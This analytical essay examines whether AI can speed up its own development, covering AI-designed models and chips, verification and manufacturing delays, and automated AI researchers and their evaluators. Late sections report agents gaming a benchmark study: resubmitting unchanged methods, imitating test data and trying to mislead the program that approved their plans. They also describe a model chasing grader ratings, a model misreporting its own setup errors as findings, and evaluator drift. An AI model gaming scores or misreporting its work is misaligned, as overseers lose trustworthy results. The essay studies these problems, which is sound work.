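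Recursive's research system, now called the Eureka Machine, worked on several stages of Flint's development. It compared designs, starting from one with 35 billion parameters of which 3 billion were active at a time, and found the combination that Recursive used. After training, it looked for ways to store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. It compressed the model's last layer to 4 bits per weight, which developers usually avoid. To recover the lost accuracy, it had the compressed model learn from the original, using answers the compressed model had generated itself. This took almost half as many training steps as the usual method, and the final model scored within 0.7 points of the original. The Eureka Machine also wrote kernels for particular laptop chips.

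It is unclear how much of the work was automatic. The headline *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) goes further than Recursive's own statement that the system "helped develop nearly every part". The system could have helped with every part even if people did most of the work on each. People also decided that Flint should be a coding model for laptops, which determined what the searches were meant to improve.

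Recursive wants a research process that improves with each model it produces, and describes Flint as a starting point. But Flint's main advantage is its speed on a laptop, and the company warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger coding models. A fast model can try more ideas in the same time, but AlphaEvolve's results with a single small model suggest that having more ideas doesn't fully make up for having weaker ones.

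Recursive could answer the question with a swap test, running the Eureka Machine with its current models and then with Flint. For now, the next model is more likely to benefit from the training methods and code developed for Flint, which people or other models can reuse. If these helped Recursive build a second, similarly ambitious model with less time or human effort, that would be some evidence that the process had improved, although the team's added experience could also explain the savings.

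## AI-designed chips, their verification and their manufacture

Google could run AlphaEvolve's faster kernel as soon as engineers had tested it, but a change to the TPU's circuits had to wait for a new chip, as all hardware improvements must. AI now does some of the design work, so the speed of the self-improvement loop depends more and more on verification and manufacturing.

### From specification to finished chip

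A chip begins as a specification of what it should do, how fast, and with how much power. Engineers turn this into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between the chip's storage elements at each tick of its clock. They simulate the design, then use software to lay out the gates and wires, a stage called physical design. The company then sends the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out.

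The factory, or fab, makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer. Another plant cuts the wafer into chips, then packages and tests them. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that fabrication took about 12 weeks on average and up to 20 for advanced chips, and that packaging and testing took about six more, so an advanced chip can take about half a year to make.

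Design usually takes longer. Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip* (2026) reports that a custom chip takes roughly two years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A new factory takes longer still. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. In 2024 it expected to spend a total of more than $65 billion on three fabs there.

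Published design times depend on the starting point used. OpenAI says Jalapeño, its first chip for running finished models, took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out, which would put the tape-out in late 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI announced on June 24, 2026 that it had begun testing the chip and planned to use it for customers later in the year. On these dates, the announcement came seven or eight months after tape-out, almost as long as OpenAI says the design took.

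OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of its chip's design. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a second-hand account of an interview with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, describes a modest contribution. Engineers had already optimized the components, and the models searched for better combinations of parameters. This made parts of the design smaller and saved some weeks. If it saved six weeks, for example, the design took about 39 weeks instead of 45, a reduction of 13 percent.

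### What verification costs

Developers can fix a software mistake with an update, but a mistake in a finished chip may require new masks and another manufacturing run, which engineers call a respin. Companies therefore work hard to find mistakes before tape-out.

Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, surveyed 604 participants for the study with the Wilson Research Group. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, says verification can take up to 70 percent of total effort, depending on the design.

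In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5 percent of respondents on custom-chip projects said their design worked the first time it was fabricated, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. The rate had long been between 30 and 33 percent, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, but Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the older figures are not directly comparable. The 2026 figure represents only 16 of the 320 respondents on such projects. Many participants also work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Siemens does not identify a cause for the decline.

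One possible cause is that parts can work separately but fail together. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though each block is correct and the software starts properly in emulation. The fault appears only when the firmware, the power supply and a real workload interact. A chip with 100 blocks has 4,950 pairs of blocks that might interact, and one with 200 has 19,900. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find out which ones do.

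SemiAnalysis estimates that chip complexity grows by about 50 percent a year and design productivity by about 20 percent. If so, the effort needed for a leading design grows by 25 percent a year (1.5/1.2 = 1.25) and doubles about every three years. This fits the former Intel employee's explanation that better computers did not shorten design cycles because more complex chips used up the gains.

AI has not yet reversed the fall in first-silicon success. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 percent of participants say they use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, mostly to find the causes of bugs and to write tests. Only 9 percent say they have integrated it broadly. First-silicon success might have fallen further without AI, so these figures don't show how much AI helps.

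*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) suggests that AI could eventually greatly reduce the work needed for some verification. It describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a fleet of AI agents and took a system from an empty code repository to tape-out in five weeks. The agents verified each layer to a stated standard, including with computer-checked proofs. Expert teams had needed years to build earlier verified systems, such as the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. The chip went out on a community shuttle, a factory run that many small projects share, so the project doesn't show how much work it would take to verify a large accelerator. A proof can cover every possible input, but only for the properties someone specified, and it can't show that the factory will print the circuit correctly.

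### AlphaChip and the dispute over its baselines

Google's AlphaChip automates one step of physical design, deciding where to put the largest components in a block of a chip. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues introduced the method in *Nature* in 2021. A neural network places the large components, mostly memory, one at a time on a grid. A conventional method then positions clusters of small logic cells around them. The program scores the layout using estimates of wire length, component density and wiring congestion, and reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to good scores.

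The network also takes as input a description of how components are connected, so it can apply what it learned on earlier blocks to a new one. Unlike a fixed layout program, AlphaChip therefore improves with practice. The paper reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* describes this as a reduction from months to hours.

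Critics objected that the paper had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version built partly from Google's public code and partly from their own reconstruction. Commercial software often produced better layouts than this version, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck.

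Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not run their method properly. The group had skipped pre-training on earlier blocks, gathered experience with a twentieth as many programs, used half as many GPUs, and stopped before training had finished. The San Diego group had explained that it could not repeat the pre-training because Google had not released the TPU blocks involved. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

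Both sides could be right about what they tested, because AlphaChip may do worse than a search that takes little compute when it has no pre-training, and better after pre-training on Google's private designs. Outsiders can't check the second claim, but Google has kept using the method. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the next chip, Trillium. Its layouts used 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 percent less wire, respectively, than those of Google's engineers.

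These figures suggest that AlphaChip was improving, though blocks differ between chips and the later ones may have suited it better. The figures don't show that the new TPUs caused any improvement. A faster TPU could train the network in less time, but AlphaChip also learned from each additional block, as a human engineer would.

### Redwood

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, California, has automated far more of the process. In August 2026, it announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system did the rest in under two weeks, including the RTL code, tests, firmware and kernels. *Redwood* (2026) reports no human intervention below the specification.

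Nobody had manufactured Redwood when Architect Labs announced it. Buntz (2026) explains in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* that the design runs at 250 megahertz on an AMD field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA let Architect Labs run real language models on the design without waiting for a factory to make the chip. But an FPGA can't show whether Redwood's own layout would reach its intended speed, overheat or suffer from manufacturing faults.

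Architect Labs reports that its tests covered at least 95 percent of every block. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests ran and how many situations on a checklist they reached, but not whether the checklist was complete. The same AI system produced the design and the tests, so it could have misread the specification the same way in both. The company reduced this risk by using commercial tools, formal proofs and the FPGA, and says the first version it moved to the FPGA had no bugs.

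After a change to the specification, the system can produce a new version, verify it and load it onto the FPGA in less than 48 hours. Architect Labs excludes whole-chip runs from this figure, because they take as long as the chip-design software needs. The AI can write a new design during a whole-chip run, but it has no pass or fail result for the previous design until the run finishes. Interactions between blocks would also show up in these runs.

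The performance figures are projections. Architect Labs used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometer process. By that estimate, it would do 1.75 times as much work as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano with 47 percent less power. Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*. Nvidia says a successor due in the first half of 2027 will double the performance of an upgraded Nano. By the time a factory could deliver Redwood chips, they may need to outperform that successor instead.

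Architect Labs also says that Qwen, a language model running on Redwood, helped design the next Redwood. *Redwood* calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement. But Qwen has the same weights on Redwood as on any other chip, so it should give essentially the same answers, only faster or more cheaply. The loop resembles the self-compiled compiler in this respect. Any feedback would come from running more copies of Qwen or running it for longer, but Redwood is a low-power chip for robots and adds little to the computing power already available in data centers.

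In November, the company presented a second design, a processor called Frostbite, whose architecture the AI agents also chose. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them during development. The agents read research papers, built simple models and settled on interaction nets, a 1990 idea that represents a program as a web of nodes. The chip can rewrite pairs of nodes at the same time without interference, so it needs no complex hardware to find parallel work.

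The agents' first specification ran to 141 pages, but the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible, so the team deleted it. Groups of agents then proposed changes and tested each one on a fast software model of the chip. The final design was 6.02 times as efficient as a simple conventional processor on the ten programs used during development, and 3.83 times as efficient on the 15 new programs.

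The smaller gain is still large, and it comes from an architecture that no person chose. This is closer to improving the designer than anything chip-design software did at Intel. But Frostbite also exists only in simulation, so both figures depend on the accuracy of the models used to estimate its power. Frostbite also can't run existing software for ordinary processors. In June, The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M to let any company design its own AI* reported that Architect Labs expected some of its AI-generated designs to tape out on advanced processes later in the year.

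### What Ricursive Intelligence has shown

Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led AlphaChip, later founded Ricursive Intelligence (unrelated to Recursive, the company behind Flint). They want AI to design better chips that then run better AI. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, hopes it can automate everything from architecture to physical design and cut design time from two or three years to days.

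Ricursive Intelligence has so far released a language model, Ripple-65B Preview. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that the company developed it from scratch for $32 million, about a tenth of what the company estimates the previous best American open-weight model on coding tasks cost. Ripple scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a coding benchmark, just ahead of that model's 80.1. The company says an internal version powers its chip-design platform, but the announcement doesn't describe a chip the platform has designed or report how much time it saves.

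For now, the company has fitted the model to the hardware by designing Ripple to train and run efficiently on Nvidia's existing chips. To complete the loop, the platform would have to design a chip that made the next Ripple better or cheaper, and a factory would also have to make that chip.

### What a two-week design would save

Suppose design and verification together take a year, and fabrication, packaging and testing take another 26 weeks, for a total of 78 weeks. If AI cuts design and verification to two weeks, as Architect Labs says it did for Redwood, the total falls to 28 weeks. The whole process is then 2.8 times as fast, although design and verification are 26 times as fast. Even if they took no time at all, the process would be only three times as fast.

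| Situation | Design takes a year | Design takes two weeks | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip through an existing factory | 78 weeks | 28 weeks | 2.8 times |
| A fault requires a second trip | 104 weeks | 54 weeks | 1.9 times |
| Verification still takes half a year | 78 weeks | 54 weeks | 1.4 times |
| The company first designs the chip, then spends three years building a factory | 234 weeks | 184 weeks | 1.3 times |

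The second row leaves out the time needed to find and fix the fault. In the third row, verification takes up half of the original year, and only the other half shrinks to two weeks. In the last row, a sensible company would start building the factory on the first day. The chip would then arrive after 182 weeks in either case, so faster design would save no time.

A company can start another design while the factory is making the last one. With two-week designs, it could complete 13 more before the first chip arrived. It could explore many more ideas this way, but none of the 13 designs could benefit from computers that use the first chip or from faults found while testing it. The company would produce designs much faster, but each full cycle of design and manufacture would still take 28 weeks. As with the uploads at Intel, this minimum generation time limits how quickly gains can build on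 one another.

AI could also shorten some of the manufacturing time, perhaps by helping engineers find the cause of a fault sooner or by improving the steps inside a fab. The table's totals don't include any such reduction, which would have to be large to change the result. If fabrication and packaging took 20 weeks instead of 26, the first total would fall from 28 weeks to 22.

### Three loops with different delays

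Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the use of existing computers. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each chip does more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the raw materials and building and running factories.

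Software improvements can run on existing chips. The main delay is training a new model, which Forethought put at about three months in 2025, and some improvements made after training take much less time. For better chip technology to matter, existing factories have to adopt it and then make enough chips. Increasing production also requires new factories, which take years to build.

A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but one batch hardly changes the world's supply of computing power. Forethought estimates, based on how fast Nvidia's sales had been growing, that printing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. If each new chip were twice as powerful as an old one, total computing power would triple in that year, only 50% more than if factories had kept printing the old design. Giving the new chips to a few large training projects first would produce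 a benefit sooner.

Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, because all the work is done on computers and AI companies can observe their own engineers. Chip technology is harder to automate because specialists pass much of their expertise directly to one another, and because hardware experiments give slower feedback.

Forethought judges whether a loop would accelerate by how much output grows when the input doubles. If output more than doubles, the next doubling comes sooner than the last. In the growth model from economics, the number of output doublings for each doubling of research input is λ/β. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, the historical figure is about 5 doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of all research inputs. Forethought expects a lower figure if only the thinking is automated,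 but still probably above 1.

| Loops that AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates | Further room to improve from the loop added |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 10^13 times |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% | about 10^6 times |
| All three | about 90% | about 10^5 times, or 10^14 using all the sun's energy |

These are Forethought's rough judgments, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The last column measures effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Robots that can build everything needed for more robots, for example, can double their output by doubling their number, as long as they have enough raw materials. By contrast, each software improvement may be harder to find than the last.

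### Whether software can outrun the supply of chips

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has recently risen 1.5-fold each year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still triple every year, rising 27-fold in the three years needed to build a chip factory.

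Recent software changes have gotten more out of the same hardware. Buntz notes that Nvidia raised the Jetson Orin Nano's peak AI performance by about two-thirds with a software upgrade. Ricursive changed its training recipe in several steps and matched the original recipe's coding performance in a 4-billion-parameter model with up to 16 times less compute. That figure may overstate the general improvement, because one change was to include much more code in the training data.

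The case against starts with the same growth rates. Algorithms improved threefold a year while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Nobody has observed how fast algorithms would improve on a fixed supply of chips, because researchers need R&D compute to test their ideas. Ricursive's experiments show why small tests aren't always enough. One design change looked good in smaller models but gave no improvement at 4 billion parameters, so the company rejected it. Another made no difference in small models and helped only at that size. Researchers who could run only the small tests would have wrongly adopted the first change and rejected the second.

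Better models may also need more hardware to run. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, which would cut a $1 billion workload to about $250,000 in six years. But they warn that more advanced AI may need much more compute, and that much useful work may depend on it. They also expect this kind of growth to slow eventually as it meets physical and practical limits, though nobody knows when.

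Someone who expects software progress to overcome hardware limits can answer that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can test more ideas. This helps most when the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as algorithms improve. It helps less if researchers must test at the scale of the newest models and those models keep growing. The estimate of 1.2 doublings doesn't settle the matter, since its range extends well below 1.

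At a threefold gain each year, software would take about 27 years to achieve the 10^13-fold improvement that Forethought considers possible. If AI made software progress ten times faster and sustained that pace, it would take less than three years, about as long as building a fab. Most of the gains would then arrive before any fab that AI had requested was finished. If the speed-up were short-lived, chips would matter much more. Forethought points out that better chips would also make new software improvements possible, so software progress could level off and then resume when fabs delivered the next generation of chips.

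## Automated AI researchers and the people who score them

For software progress to speed up enough to outpace the supply of chips, AI would have to be good at research, which includes choosing a problem, deciding what would count as a solution, picking the next experiment and working out what the results mean. AI has improved fastest where people have already set the goal and decided how to score it.

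### Research with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

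Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and doesn't represent a speed-up in real training. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel that experts had already tuned, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. The comparison between Claude models is more informative because they all started from the same code. Comparing them with people is rougher, since the result doesn't show how far a person would get in a week.

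A better model also helps people do this kind of work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the AI evaluator METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to Yudkowsky's perturbation test, because only the model changed. But it was a pilot with one task, which came with its own measure of success.

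In another experiment, published in April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share a method recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 percent, a method that reached 70 percent would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

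If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours, so the result doesn't show that the agents did better per hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This last limitation matters most for self-improvement, because a method that works only on small models can't improve the large ones doing the research.

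### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems. Some alignment failures, in which an AI does not behave as its developers intend, already have public benchmarks. These failures include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

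For each of ten such failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behavior out of a small open-weight model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, described it in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

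Each failure had three to five benchmarks, with a perfect score of 1. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

The total was the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent gained nothing from a method whose fraction was 0 on any benchmark. For example, fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

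For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimized a single benchmark, the result did not generalize.

To compare the agents with people, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers' ideas covered, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods and so was partly due to luck.

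They also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents apparently didn't need a person to suggest an approach to problems like these, although people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

One part of the study came closer to AI improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This shows that one Claude model can do useful work on a stronger one. But the work improved how Opus 4.8 behaved,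 and the study did not test whether Opus 4.8 also became a better researcher.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement in real work. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the human's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

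The human's choice had room for improvement at all of these moments, so even an adviser no better than the researcher would often have won. To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic ran the same test on a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

The two results allow a rough estimate of how Claude would do if it made every decision. Suppose researchers go astray at a fraction q of all moments, and the 20 percent figure applies to Mythos Preview. Its suggestion would then be better at a fraction

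0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This is more than half only if q, the fraction of the time that researchers go astray, is above about 0.68. A researcher would do better to ask Claude only after taking a wrong turn, but noticing a wrong turn early is a large part of research judgement.

Models do better when they can learn from a series of experiments on one problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but a fixed coding agent implemented the experiments, so programming skill should not have affected the comparison much. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100 GPU.

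Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill by how little computing power it takes to reach a given score, so someone who needs half as much as an expert is twice as skilled. By this measure, the best model's skill was 2.3 times that shown in the best expert attempt on each task, and the models' skill had been doubling about every three months. On tasks like these, a laboratory would get as much from its existing chips with the model as from 2.3 times as many chips with the expert. Better judgement can therefore make up for some of the shortage of R&D compute, but it can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month.

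### Choosing between proposals

The situation is different when a model has to judge a project before anyone has run it. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers reviewed the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who reported strong confidence.

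The best model, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the experts in 77 percent. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than guessing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

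The human figure applies only to unusually clear cases. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was 53 percent. Discussing the cases and requiring strong confidence raised it to 68 percent, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it further. A commenter on a copy of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

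Nobody carried out the proposed projects either, so the labels record only the experts' preferences, which may have been wrong. Expert error can't easily explain the models' low scores, though. If expert opinion is at all reliable, a model with much better judgement than the experts should still agree with them well over half the time.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs where the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal answered it.

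A larger benchmark would reduce the uncertainty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and uses reviewers' soundness scores as labels. But soundness is only one part of judgement, because a study can use a sound method to answer a question that doesn't matter.

TASTE and TasteVal are compatible because they measure different skills. In TasteVal, someone had already chosen the problem, and the model could learn from each experiment whether its approach was working. In TASTE, the model had to predict which project experts would value, with no result to learn from. An AI could be excellent at the skill TasteVal measures and still need people to decide what it should work on.

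### Research at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models tried 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. The score therefore doesn't mean that AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

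The automated researchers could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automated loop that accepted this finding could spend its next round of experiments on a weakness that didn't exist.

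*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the second round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although they score about equally on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

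Epoch's tasks are few and reflect one organization's standards. They are still useful because people graded whole pieces of work, including parts that a program can't easily check. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark results shows how much a benchmark can miss.

### How a fixed evaluator limits a loop

A loop with a fixed evaluator can stop because its scores get close to the maximum. Once the agents had recovered 97 percent of the gap in the supervision experiment, even a far better researcher could have raised the score by only three points. To continue, someone has to choose a harder problem or a better measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that people must keep adapting their benchmarks as models become more capable.

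A subtler limit is that an evaluator may not recognize an important advance. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe two kinds of progress: finding better solutions within an existing set of concepts, and inventing a concept that makes new solutions possible. They propose that a new concept, π, is worth having if it satisfies two conditions. One is that it saves more than it costs:

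L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

L(π) is the length of the concept's definition. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that the system can find within its search budget, and L′(f) is that length once the concept is available. The sums cover all the tasks under consideration. The other condition is that the concept lets the system solve some tasks that it couldn't solve before within the same budget.

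Suppose a concept takes 100 lines of code to define and saves 10 lines on every task. An evaluator with five tasks would reject it because it adds 100 lines and saves only 50, even though it would save 500 over 50 tasks. The evaluator could judge the concept correctly if it had the other 45 tasks, but sometimes nobody can state them until the concept exists. Cao and Yang mention entropy and information as concepts whose value became clear only through the theories and technologies people later built on them.

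Cao and Yang distinguish this problem from slow verification. A drug trial may take years, but people know in advance what success would look like. With a new concept, there may be no standard of success. Human scientists cope partly because many of them follow their own curiosity, so someone keeps working on an apparently useless idea until others find a use for it. A loop that keeps only the highest-scoring methods would discard such ideas. It could keep some of them for variety, as AlphaEvolve's database does, but it would still need a way to choose which ones.

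A fixed evaluator can also skew research toward what it measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents tried, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation raised its score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents created training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed.

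The study had many safeguards: the agents never saw the test questions, a monitor read their code, and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data. The agents also weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. A more capable AI researcher that pursued its score harder would need a stronger evaluator, so the same evaluator can become less effective as the researchers it scores improve.

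Evaluation time also sets a minimum on generation time. Scoring about 150 methods in 48 hours was possible because each needed only half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked on a task for three days, the same five agents, each testing one method at a time, would need 90 days to test 150. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment research could fall behind for this reason, while abilities that are easier to measure keep improving quickly. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will work, so that the agents run only the most promising ones. This would save time only if the model's predictions were good, and TASTE gives little reason to expect that yet.

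### Evaluators that improve too

One solution is to let the evaluator improve along with the researcher. A more capable model might notice an experimental flaw that an older one missed, or see the value of an unfamiliar idea. Compiler bootstrapping never offered this option, because the test suites stayed as people had written them. The danger is that the evaluator comes to favor whatever the researcher already does.

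There is some evidence of this tendency. In the second Epoch test, models preferred their own output to better human work. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised literary translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. They made the text more like the reviser's own writing and did less to correct errors in the draft. The survey also cites an influential earlier finding that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse.

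Drift in the evaluators' standards could be hard to detect from inside the loop. Suppose each new evaluator keeps 95 percent of the previous one's standards and the other 5 percent get worse. Each evaluator would look reliable compared with its predecessor, but after ten generations only about 60 percent (0.95^10) of the original standards would remain. Scores could rise throughout, because the researcher and the evaluator would be changing in the same direction.

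*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst outcome for safety research. Automated researchers would produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would go ahead with false confidence. That would be worse than the researchers failing to find a way to align the next model and knowing that they had failed. It could happen even if none of the agents intended any harm, because it only requires that their mistakes be hard to spot.

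Comparing every new evaluator with a fixed reference, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does, would limit drift, but it also brings back some of the limitations of a fixed evaluator. If people reject every judgment they disagree with, they will also reject those in which the AI was right. A better check is an outcome that neither side controls, such as whether an experiment produces the predicted result. Experiments are often slow and expensive, though, and they can't answer every question.

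### Whether most progress needs good judgement

Chen and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is the bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement they survey. They rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided judgment of its own work, and observe that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement comes from loops with the most reliable evaluators. This fits the results above, although the pattern may partly reflect where researchers have looked. Code and mathematics are easy to check, so people have put much effort into training models on them. Chen and colleagues also had no access to most of what happens inside the leading companies.

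Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most in research and that AI can't yet do it well. It replies that ideas as important as the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does well. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic's rival Google DeepMind, likewise attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up.

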